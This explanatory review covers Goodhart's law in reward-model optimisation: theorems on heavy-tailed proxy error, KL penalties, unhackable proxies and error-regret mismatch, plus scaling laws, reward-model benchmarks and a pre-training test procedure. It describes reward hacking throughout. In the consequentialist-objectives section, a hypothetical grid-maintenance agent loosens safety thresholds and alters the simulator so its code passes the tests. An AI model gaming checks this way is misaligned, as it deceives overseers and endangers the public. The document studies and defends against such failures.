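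El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish optimisation that becomes useless from optimisation that becomes harmful. In their example of the useless kind, the true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed. If the error averages 0.1, the top 10 per cent of candidates by proxy score have an average true value of 0.90, and so do the top 1 per cent and the top millionth, because stricter selection only finds larger errors.

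Optimisation is harmful when stricter selection lowers the true value. This happens in the last column of the table after a score of about 4, although even the highest scores are no worse on average than a random choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find this pattern when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true value. For such errors, they suggest a rough limit on how small a share of candidates one should select:

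$$\alpha \approx \sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and goal among all candidates. With a correlation of 0.99, one should select no fewer than the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors there is no such limit.

The correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring candidates can fall sharply even when selecting on the proxy still improves the goal. In the example with two normal variables, the correlation is 0.71 among all candidates, 0.30 in the top 1 per cent and 0.19 in the top millionth, while the average true value rises from 0 to 1.9 to 3.5. The correlation falls because the selected scores lie close together, so they explain less of the remaining variation in true value.

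### Errors that depend on the true value

The results so far assume that errors are equally likely on good and bad candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If the true value and the error are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, the expected true value of candidates that score above a high threshold *m* is approximately

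$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\; m.$$

When the true value and the error have equal variances, the expected true value at proxy score *m* is *m*/2, whatever their covariance. If the true value varies more than the error, the expected true value is always a positive fraction of *m*, so stronger optimisation keeps raising it. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the true value keeps rising even though its correlation with the proxy among the selected candidates goes to zero.

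The fraction can be negative if the error varies more than the true value. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$ it is −0.25, so candidates with higher scores have lower true values on average. But the proxy is then negatively correlated with the true value among all candidates too, at about −0.35, which a team could discover from a random sample. Under joint normality, selecting for extreme scores cannot reverse the direction of the relationship that holds among ordinary candidates.

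That protection disappears when the error has a heavy tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the true value follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and the largest errors fall mostly on the worst candidates. In one version, the chance that the error exceeds *x* is $1/x^2$, and candidates with proxy scores above a high threshold *m* have an average true value of about $1/m^2$. At a threshold of 20, that average is about 0.0025, close to the minimum and far below the 1 expected from a random choice. Extreme selection would also have returned an average of 1 if the errors were independent of the true value.

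In one construction by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the true value of the selected candidates counterintuitively falls faster as the threshold rises if the tail is lighter. A team therefore can't judge how dangerous a proxy is from the thickness of the tail alone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also describe a worst case in which the error averages zero at every level of true value, yet stronger selection drives the expected true value down without limit because the worst candidates have the thickest tails.

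### Penalties for leaving the starting policy

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. They usually measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over answers the new policy produces, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero if the policy has not changed.

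*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, but no more true value than the starting policy.

Suppose the chance that the starting policy's answer has an error above *x* is $1/x^2$, and the errors are independent of true value. A new policy behaves like the old one 999 times in 1,000. The remaining time, it gives one of the answers with an error above one million, which the old policy gave once in a trillion. The KL divergence is then at most

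$$0.001 \times \ln(10^{12}) \approx 0.028.$$

Those rare answers have an average error of two million, so the average proxy reward rises by about 2,000 while the average true value stays the same. A heavier penalty does not prevent this, because the reward grows in proportion to the size of the error, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that size. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.028 could not raise the average error by as much as a quarter of a point.

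The theorem shows that such policies exist, but a training run that samples far fewer than a trillion answers might never find one. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent, weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach ever higher true value. Their measurements of existing reward models were consistent with light tails.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that harmful optimisation is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because nobody has described the gap between what developers intend and what their models learn, and the conditions for a better outcome are narrow. But the lack of a description is not evidence that the gap has a heavy tail, and measurements by Kwa and colleagues suggest light tails for the reward models they tested. Maier and colleagues also argue that developers cannot locate the point of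 failure in advance. For sequential decisions, geometry shows what developers would need to know to stop optimising in time.

### Proxies that no policy can exploit

In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses one action after another, and its return is the total reward it collects over time. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. They prove that, when policies may choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or, trivially, if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same expected return.

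A household robot illustrates the proof. It spends a share *x* of its time vacuuming, a share *y* washing dishes, and the rest idle. The true return is $2x + y$ and the proxy return is $x + 2y$. The true return rises fastest in the direction (2, 1), and the proxy return in the direction (1, 2). Whenever these directions differ, moving in some direction raises one return and lowers the other. Here, shifting time from vacuuming to washing dishes raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

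The same argument works for longer tasks, because a policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. The argument does not work if the robot has only a few fixed programs and cannot mix them. In that case, useful unhackable proxies always exist, because a proxy only has to avoid reversing the ranking of any two programs.

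A hackable proxy can still lead to the best policy. Suppose the true return values vacuuming at 2 and washing dishes at 1, while the proxy counts only vacuuming. The proxy is hackable because moving from 10 per cent vacuuming and 90 per cent washing dishes to 20 per cent vacuuming and no washing raises the proxy but cuts the true return from 1.1 to 0.4. Yet vacuuming all the time maximises both the proxy and the true return. Unhackability covers every possible change of policy, but a developer may need a guarantee only for the changes that training will make.

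### Where to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry to explain why true return often rises and then falls. Suppose the robot starts idle and training follows the proxy's arrow.

| Stage of training | Vacuuming | Washing dishes | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No idle time left | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
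| Proxy at its maximum | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

While the robot has idle time, training can increase both vacuuming and dishwashing, which raises both the proxy return and the true return. Once it has no idle time, training can raise the proxy return only by replacing vacuuming with dishwashing, which lowers the true return. This happens because the limit on the robot's time rules out changes that raise both returns, not because the proxy has become less accurate.

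This suggests a stopping rule. Let $\theta$ be an upper limit on the angle between the true arrow and the proxy's arrow, and $\varphi$ the angle between the proxy's arrow and the direction in which training is moving the policy. The angle between that direction and the true arrow is then at most $\theta + \varphi$, so the true return cannot fall as long as

$$\theta + \varphi \le 90^\circ.$$

For the robot, $\theta$ is about 37 degrees. $\varphi$ starts at zero and jumps to about 72 degrees when the idle time runs out. The rule therefore stops training at a true return of 1.33, before the return falls to 1.

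Stopping early can mean a lower true return. The best policy has a true return of 2, which the robot never reaches. If the proxy had been correct, a developer who used the same limit on $\theta$ would have stopped at 1.67 instead of 2. The rule also requires a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Nobody can write down the true reward, so a developer would have to estimate that limit from oracle evaluations or assume it.

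### Low test error and high regret

Developers usually test a reward model on data like its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can do very well on such a test and still produce a policy with high regret, a problem the paper calls an error-regret mismatch.

In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. People can write a harmful answer in many styles, such as one that replaces every space with a cat emoji, and some styles will hardly appear in the training data. Suppose harmful answers in one rare style make up one in 10,000 training examples, and the reward model gives them the highest possible score instead of the lowest. This adds only 0.0001 of the reward range to the average error. But a policy that maximises the learned reward may give a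 harmful answer in that style every time.

Low enough error does guarantee low regret, provided the training data cover every possible action in every situation. Let *D* be the distribution of the training data over these state-action pairs, and *L* the largest acceptable regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. The regret is below *L* if the average error, as a share of the reward range, is less than

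$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{range} J}{\operatorname{range} R}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L.$$

Here *R* is the reward for one action, *J* is the expected return of a policy, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which each step discounts later rewards. The product $(1-\gamma)\operatorname{range} J/\operatorname{range} R$ is at most 1. The critical term is the minimum, which is the probability of the rarest pair in the data. If that probability is one in a million and the acceptable regret is 10 per cent, the average error must be below 0.00000007 of the reward range. No proof could relax this requirement by more than a factor of $\sqrt 2$.

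A developer who fixes an error limit in advance has no such guarantee. The training data are unsafe in the worst case whenever a bad policy stays within situations and actions that make up less of the data than the limit. If the limit is 1 per cent and more than 100 bad policies behave in completely different ways, no dataset is safe, because the behaviour of at least one of them must make up less than 1 per cent of the data. Collecting more examples of one harmful style leaves a smaller share for the others.

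Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point gives a weaker guarantee that, if the proxy's error is low enough, the trained policy will have lower regret than the starting policy, unless the starting policy was already the best choice under the penalty. But Fluri and colleagues prove that low error can still accompany high regret under a KL penalty if every prompt has a bad answer that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. They expect language models to meet this condition because these models concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

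All these negative results concern the worst case. They show that a reward model with low test error can lead to a bad policy, but not how often training would produce such a reward model. Lukas Fluri expects deep learning to do better than the worst case and calls the results weak evidence that current alignment methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

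Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent about human preferences to make full optimisation safe. They consider consequentialist objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. Both steps raise the reward, and together they create a risk of a catastrophic blackout. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that acted at random would be unlikely to get a single change accepted.

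Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy that uses no information about the world or about the designer's preferences. For the grid, this is roughly its value under today's human management. The second, $\bar V$, is the average true reward when a capable agent fully optimises an objective unrelated to those preferences. They assume that $\bar V$ is far lower than the first baseline, because such an agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose.

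Their main theorem states that a proxy that avoids catastrophe must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{q} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-q}\right]$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here *p* is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which an agent could bring about any one particular outcome, and *q* is $\bar V$ plus half the standard deviation of the true reward under the unrelated objective.

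A simple case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, so picking out a safe one takes about 10 bits. Suppose also that outcomes fall into 1,000 groups, only one of which will turn out to be possible. The designer does not know which one, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in every group, which takes about 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 bits.

The size of this requirement in practice depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and an agent with an unrelated objective has a one in a trillion chance of producing an outcome worth 1 and otherwise produces one worth 0. The expression in brackets is then about 9.5 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a probability of one in a billion, the proxy needs about 9.5 billion bits, or 1.2 gigabytes. That is a lot of information about preferences, but not obviously infeasible.

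Marklund and colleagues expect far more. They treat an outcome as the record of everything the agent will observe, estimate that specifying one might take terabytes, and multiply this by millions or billions of outcomes. In the example, the bracket alone would reach a terabyte only if a good outcome under an unrelated objective were about as unlikely as correctly guessing a four-terabyte file.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent across outcomes, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about a nearly identical blackout. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping similar outcomes that have the same reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays just as large, but their argument depends on all the outcomes in a group being possible or impossible together. If a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent one in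 1,000 chance of being possible, at least one is possible 63 per cent of the time. The factor $1/p$ then drops from 1,000 to about 1.6. "The lights stay on" is a group of this kind, since a competent operator can achieve it in many ways.

Another assumption is that what people value is independent of what is possible. People form many of their preferences in the world they live in, so a designer's examples probably cover attainable outcomes much better than a random list would. The theorem also requires the agent to know its environment and optimise the proxy fully. Developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model that no longer learns. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a model would behave as if it were maximising a fixed objective, so their claim that the results apply to any objective from a modern development process is stronger than the theorem supports.

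Limiting the agent's capability can make the same imperfect proxy useful. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. They add a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to the best uninformed policies and prove that, for any positive limit on information, some proxy within that limit, optimised at some strength, gives better results than those policies. The only condition is that some of the uninformed policies may in fact be better than others, so that choosing among them can help. The theorem does not provide a way to find the right proxy or strength, or to estimate the gain.

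The easiest assumption for designers to change is that the proxy stays fixed. If an agent managing a power grid loosens a safety threshold, someone who notices can correct the reward before the next update, and an agent that is unsure about an outcome can ask. Designers then have to specify less in advance, but this only works for mistakes that people notice before they cause a blackout.

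## Testing a reward model before training against it

The worst-case theorems don't show whether a particular reward model will produce a bad policy, or how far training can go before it does. Developers can find out some of this before full training by labelling the policy's own answers, optimising a little and checking the results.

### How training moves a policy

A developer starts with comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers to a prompt. The reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score *r*. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that people prefer answer *y* to answer *z* is

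$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}.$$

The policy then generates answers to new prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. The updated policy generates the next batch, so after many rounds the reward model may be scoring answers unlike any in the human comparisons it was trained on.

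In symbols, the KL divergence of a policy $\pi$ from its starting policy $\pi_0$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = E_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a policy stops giving answers that made up half of its old probability and doubles the probability of the rest, it has moved by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Best-of-n also changes which answers users see, and its KL divergence has an exact formula if no two answers have the same score. Let *u* be the share of the starting policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. For one random answer, *u* is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of *n*, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, which is also the ratio of the new probability to the old. The divergence is therefore

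$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

That is 0.64 nats for four candidates, 1.84 for 16 and 5.9 for 1,000, whether the reward model is good or useless.

### Why true reward rises and then falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the first systematic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with it and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

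With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gain in gold score followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The fitted constant $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the largest gain is 1.25, at a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 candidates. The gain disappears at four times that divergence, which would take about 200 billion candidates. Few developers will draw that many, but reinforcement learning can keep moving the policy for as long as it runs. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak.

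The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to 1,000 candidates, and it predicted the results up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning cannot be right at the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

Independent, normally distributed errors would slow the rise in the gold score but could not reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which the policy's answers become unlike those in the reward model's training data. They did not test this explanation separately, and heavy-tailed errors could also make the score fall.

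Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning diverged far more from the initial policy than best-of-n did to reach a similar proxy score, so a safe divergence limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues suspect this depends on the training settings.

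Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that DPO and related methods still deteriorate in a similar way at high divergence.

### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, but no clean formula for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a random share *p* of all answers suits any given prompt. If the developer has *M* comparisons and the policy may move at most *K* nats, its average gain over the starting policy is at most

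$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from *K* follows from an inequality that holds for every $t > 0$:

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A policy that moves 2 nats can therefore gain at most $2\sigma$, and one that moves 8 nats at most $4\sigma$.

The data limit how well the policy can do because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and on average at most 2*pM* of those suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of these. On average, the best of that many normal values exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$.

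This limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. Going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons raises it from about 5.2$\sigma$ to 5.6$\sigma$ when *p* = 1, and from 3.6$\sigma$ to 4.2$\sigma$ when *p* = 0.001. Aouad and colleagues also show that, for large budgets, a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a factor of about $\sqrt 2$ of the limit. Their method compares every pair within a small set of answers (774 answers for 300,000 comparisons).

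Real reward models can generalize from one answer to another. For example, they can learn that arithmetic mistakes make an answer worse. The theory doesn't include this generalization, except that *p* loosely represents how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to the next. So the formula isn't guaranteed to hold for language models, and the evidence for using it comes from the experiment.

In that experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters provided the gold labels, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, keeping 300 comparisons per prompt. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and looked for the number of candidates at which best-of-n reached its highest gold score.

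For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variance in these peaks, compared with 99.0 per cent for a line in $\ln M$ and 57 per cent for a line in *M*. With the two larger proxies and noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ also fitted better than $\ln M$. The peaks still grew slowly when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. They did not train a policy or use human labels, and the figure for 3 million comparisons comes from the formula alone.

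Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the budget *K* grow in step with $\ln(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model's errors. Nobody knows *p* for real prompts, so the rule can't determine *K* itself, only how fast *K* should grow with the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising *K* by about 2.3 nats, which in best-of-n means sampling about ten times as many candidates.

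The bound also does not predict a fall in true reward. In the theoretical model, an ideal reward model scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons, and optimising harder against it never lowers the average true reward. A fall therefore means the reward model has errors beyond those caused by a lack of data. A developer needs fresh oracle labels to find where the fall begins, just as the researchers needed the gold model to locate each peak.

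### Accuracy as a predictor of training results

Benchmarks usually rate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs or small groups of answers in which it gives the better answer the highest score. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, were among the first to test whether accuracy predicts the result of optimisation. They trained ten reward models on the same preferences after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of proxy and gold standard. For each pair, they divided the true gain from optimising against the proxy by the gain from optimising against the gold standard.

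The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies. Using five answers per prompt instead of two made accuracy a slightly better predictor, but in PPO five answers had no clear advantage when the number of human comparisons was the same. These reward models differed mainly in how many wrong labels they were trained on. Reward models used in practice also differ in their training data and underlying language models, so accuracy could be a less reliable predictor for them.

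### Accurate reward models that slow training down

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the distances between them. In the simplest model of training, each answer *y* has its own adjustable parameter, which grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the policy's answers. If all the likely answers have nearly the same reward, the policy hardly moves, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

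*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines reward variance as the variance of the scores among the policy's answers to a prompt. It proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

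They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. The sixth proxy was the true reward with its scores compressed closer together but kept in the same order. The table shows three of the trained proxies, the compressed reward and the true reward, all on a common scale.

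| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward improved the policy more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on one proxy worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and the artificial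 one strongly influences them.

High variance cannot make up for low accuracy. One public reward model had the highest variance for every policy that Razin and colleagues tried, and training against it raised the proxy score the most, but the true reward did not rise correspondingly. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner when training used a proxy than when it used the true reward, and it sometimes fell. Variance does not matter for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

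Some reward model errors can speed up training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that a policy can get stuck on mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. Suppose a policy gives a bad answer worth 0 with probability 0.69, a mediocre one worth 0.6 with probability 0.30 and the best one, worth 1, with probability 0.01. The average reward is 0.19. By the formula above, the mediocre answer's parameter initially grows at a rate of 0.30 × 0.41 ≈ 0.12, and the best answer's at only 0.01 × 0.81 ≈ 0.008. If the reward model wrongly scored the mediocre answer 0, only the best answer would become more likely.

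Shang and colleagues used this theory to design versions of accuracy that account for how much each error harms training. These versions usually correlated better with results after training than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

### Good benchmark scores and poor training results

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' benchmark scores with their results in both best-of-n selection and training. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones, in areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of using the reward model to choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT.

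The researchers then trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 reward models. Before training, it scored 54.1 on average across nine tasks.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Tasks, best-of-16 | Tasks, after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu, with other training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
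| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

A developer who chose the reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, would have picked the worst of the 14. It raised the policy's result by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1. If the three reward models trained on reversed preferences are excluded, the correlation between benchmark score and result after PPO is about −0.72. The researchers picked these reward models to cover different cases, so other selections would give other correlations.

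Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training. The Llama-based reward models also gave the best results when they chose among the starting policy's answers. They could evidently rank those answers well, so the problem must have come from the spread of their scores or from answers that appeared only during training, though Malik and colleagues did not establish which. They repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap, and four other benchmarks were misleading in the same way. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to a model from the policy's own lineage, instead of using the finished reward model.

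### Benchmarks from 2026

*R-Align* (2026) examines judges that write out reasons before giving a verdict. Their accuracy on three benchmarks correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the performance of the trained policies. A score that also counts the quality of the reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The comparison included judges that the researchers had developed. On one benchmark, the judges' accuracy ranged only from 73 to 76 per cent, which tends to weaken any correlation.

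*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise which of two good answers a particular user wants. No reward model got more than 75.94 per cent right in any subject area. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and later results was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, compared with at most 0.14 for two older personalised benchmarks. Ma and colleagues describe the benchmark as highly predictive, but they compared only six reward models, and with six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

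The later results can themselves be a weak standard. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, checks its predictions against best-of-16 results measured by BERTScore, which compares a text with a reference answer. The paper acknowledges that BERTScore does not fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that give only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on a fixed set of stories, but when the judges were used to train policies, the verdict-only judges produced the better peak result in seven of eight matched settings. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a peak rating of 961. The one trained with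 the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460.

The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. The gold judge gives only verdicts, and it may share errors with the smaller judges of the same type. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive.

### A test before the full run

A developer can begin by having the policy that is about to be trained answer each of a few hundred training prompts several times, then labelling the answers with the oracle. The evidence for using the policy's own answers is mixed. Razin and colleagues found that reward models trained the policy badly when they had high accuracy on a public dataset but low accuracy on the policy's answers. Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage in testing on the policy's answers, but their reward models differed only in label noise and probably had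 similar strengths and weaknesses on different kinds of answer. Wen and colleagues also found that, for PPO, accuracy predicted results better when the test compared very good answers with middling ones, so the sample should contain some of the policy's best answers.

The developer can use these labels to check how well the reward model orders answers, by measuring agreement between the labels and the scores within each prompt. Checking the spread requires only the scores. To compare spread across reward models, the developer can divide each model's scores by their standard deviation over the same large and varied set of answers, then calculate the variance within each prompt. No published threshold defines how much spread is enough. A reward model that orders answers well but has little spread may still be suitable for best-of-n.

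The next step is a short optimisation with best-of-n, which needs no training. Labelling its choices at several pool sizes shows how true reward changes with divergence. Suppose the gain is 0.99 standard deviations with 16 candidates (*d* = 1.35) and 1.22 with 256 (*d* = 2.13). Dividing each gain by *d* gives 0.73 and 0.57, and a line through those values has $\alpha \approx 1$ and $\beta \approx 0.2$. The fitted curve then peaks at roughly 1,400 candidates. A line can be drawn through any two points, so the developer should label the choices at other pool sizes to check whether the curve fits.

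That curve does not apply to reinforcement learning, and the Llama-based reward models show that training can be almost useless even after excellent best-of-n results. The developer therefore also needs to do a short training run with the intended algorithm and save the policy at regular intervals.

The oracle then labels new answers from each saved policy. If its scores have a standard deviation of 1, about 400 labelled answers from each of two policies give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of 0.2 in the average score. Fewer are enough if both policies answer the same prompts. If the proxy score keeps rising but the oracle's score does not, the developer can return to an earlier policy, or collect comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model.

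Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model. Splitting a total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score. With $\beta = 0.2$ and $d = 5$, four rounds would add about 1.4 standard deviations. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. They did not test it.

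A short run can miss problems that appear later. In the experiment on stories, the policy trained against the trained reasoning judge reached a much higher peak than the policy trained against the same model without that training, but by step 460 it was behind, 501 to 542. Rare errors are even harder to detect. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong scores on answers that the starting policy almost never gives have a negligible effect on a sufficiently short run, but this guarantee weakens exponentially as training gets longer. The developer therefore has to keep labelling new answers throughout the full run and repeat the whole test whenever the reward model changes.
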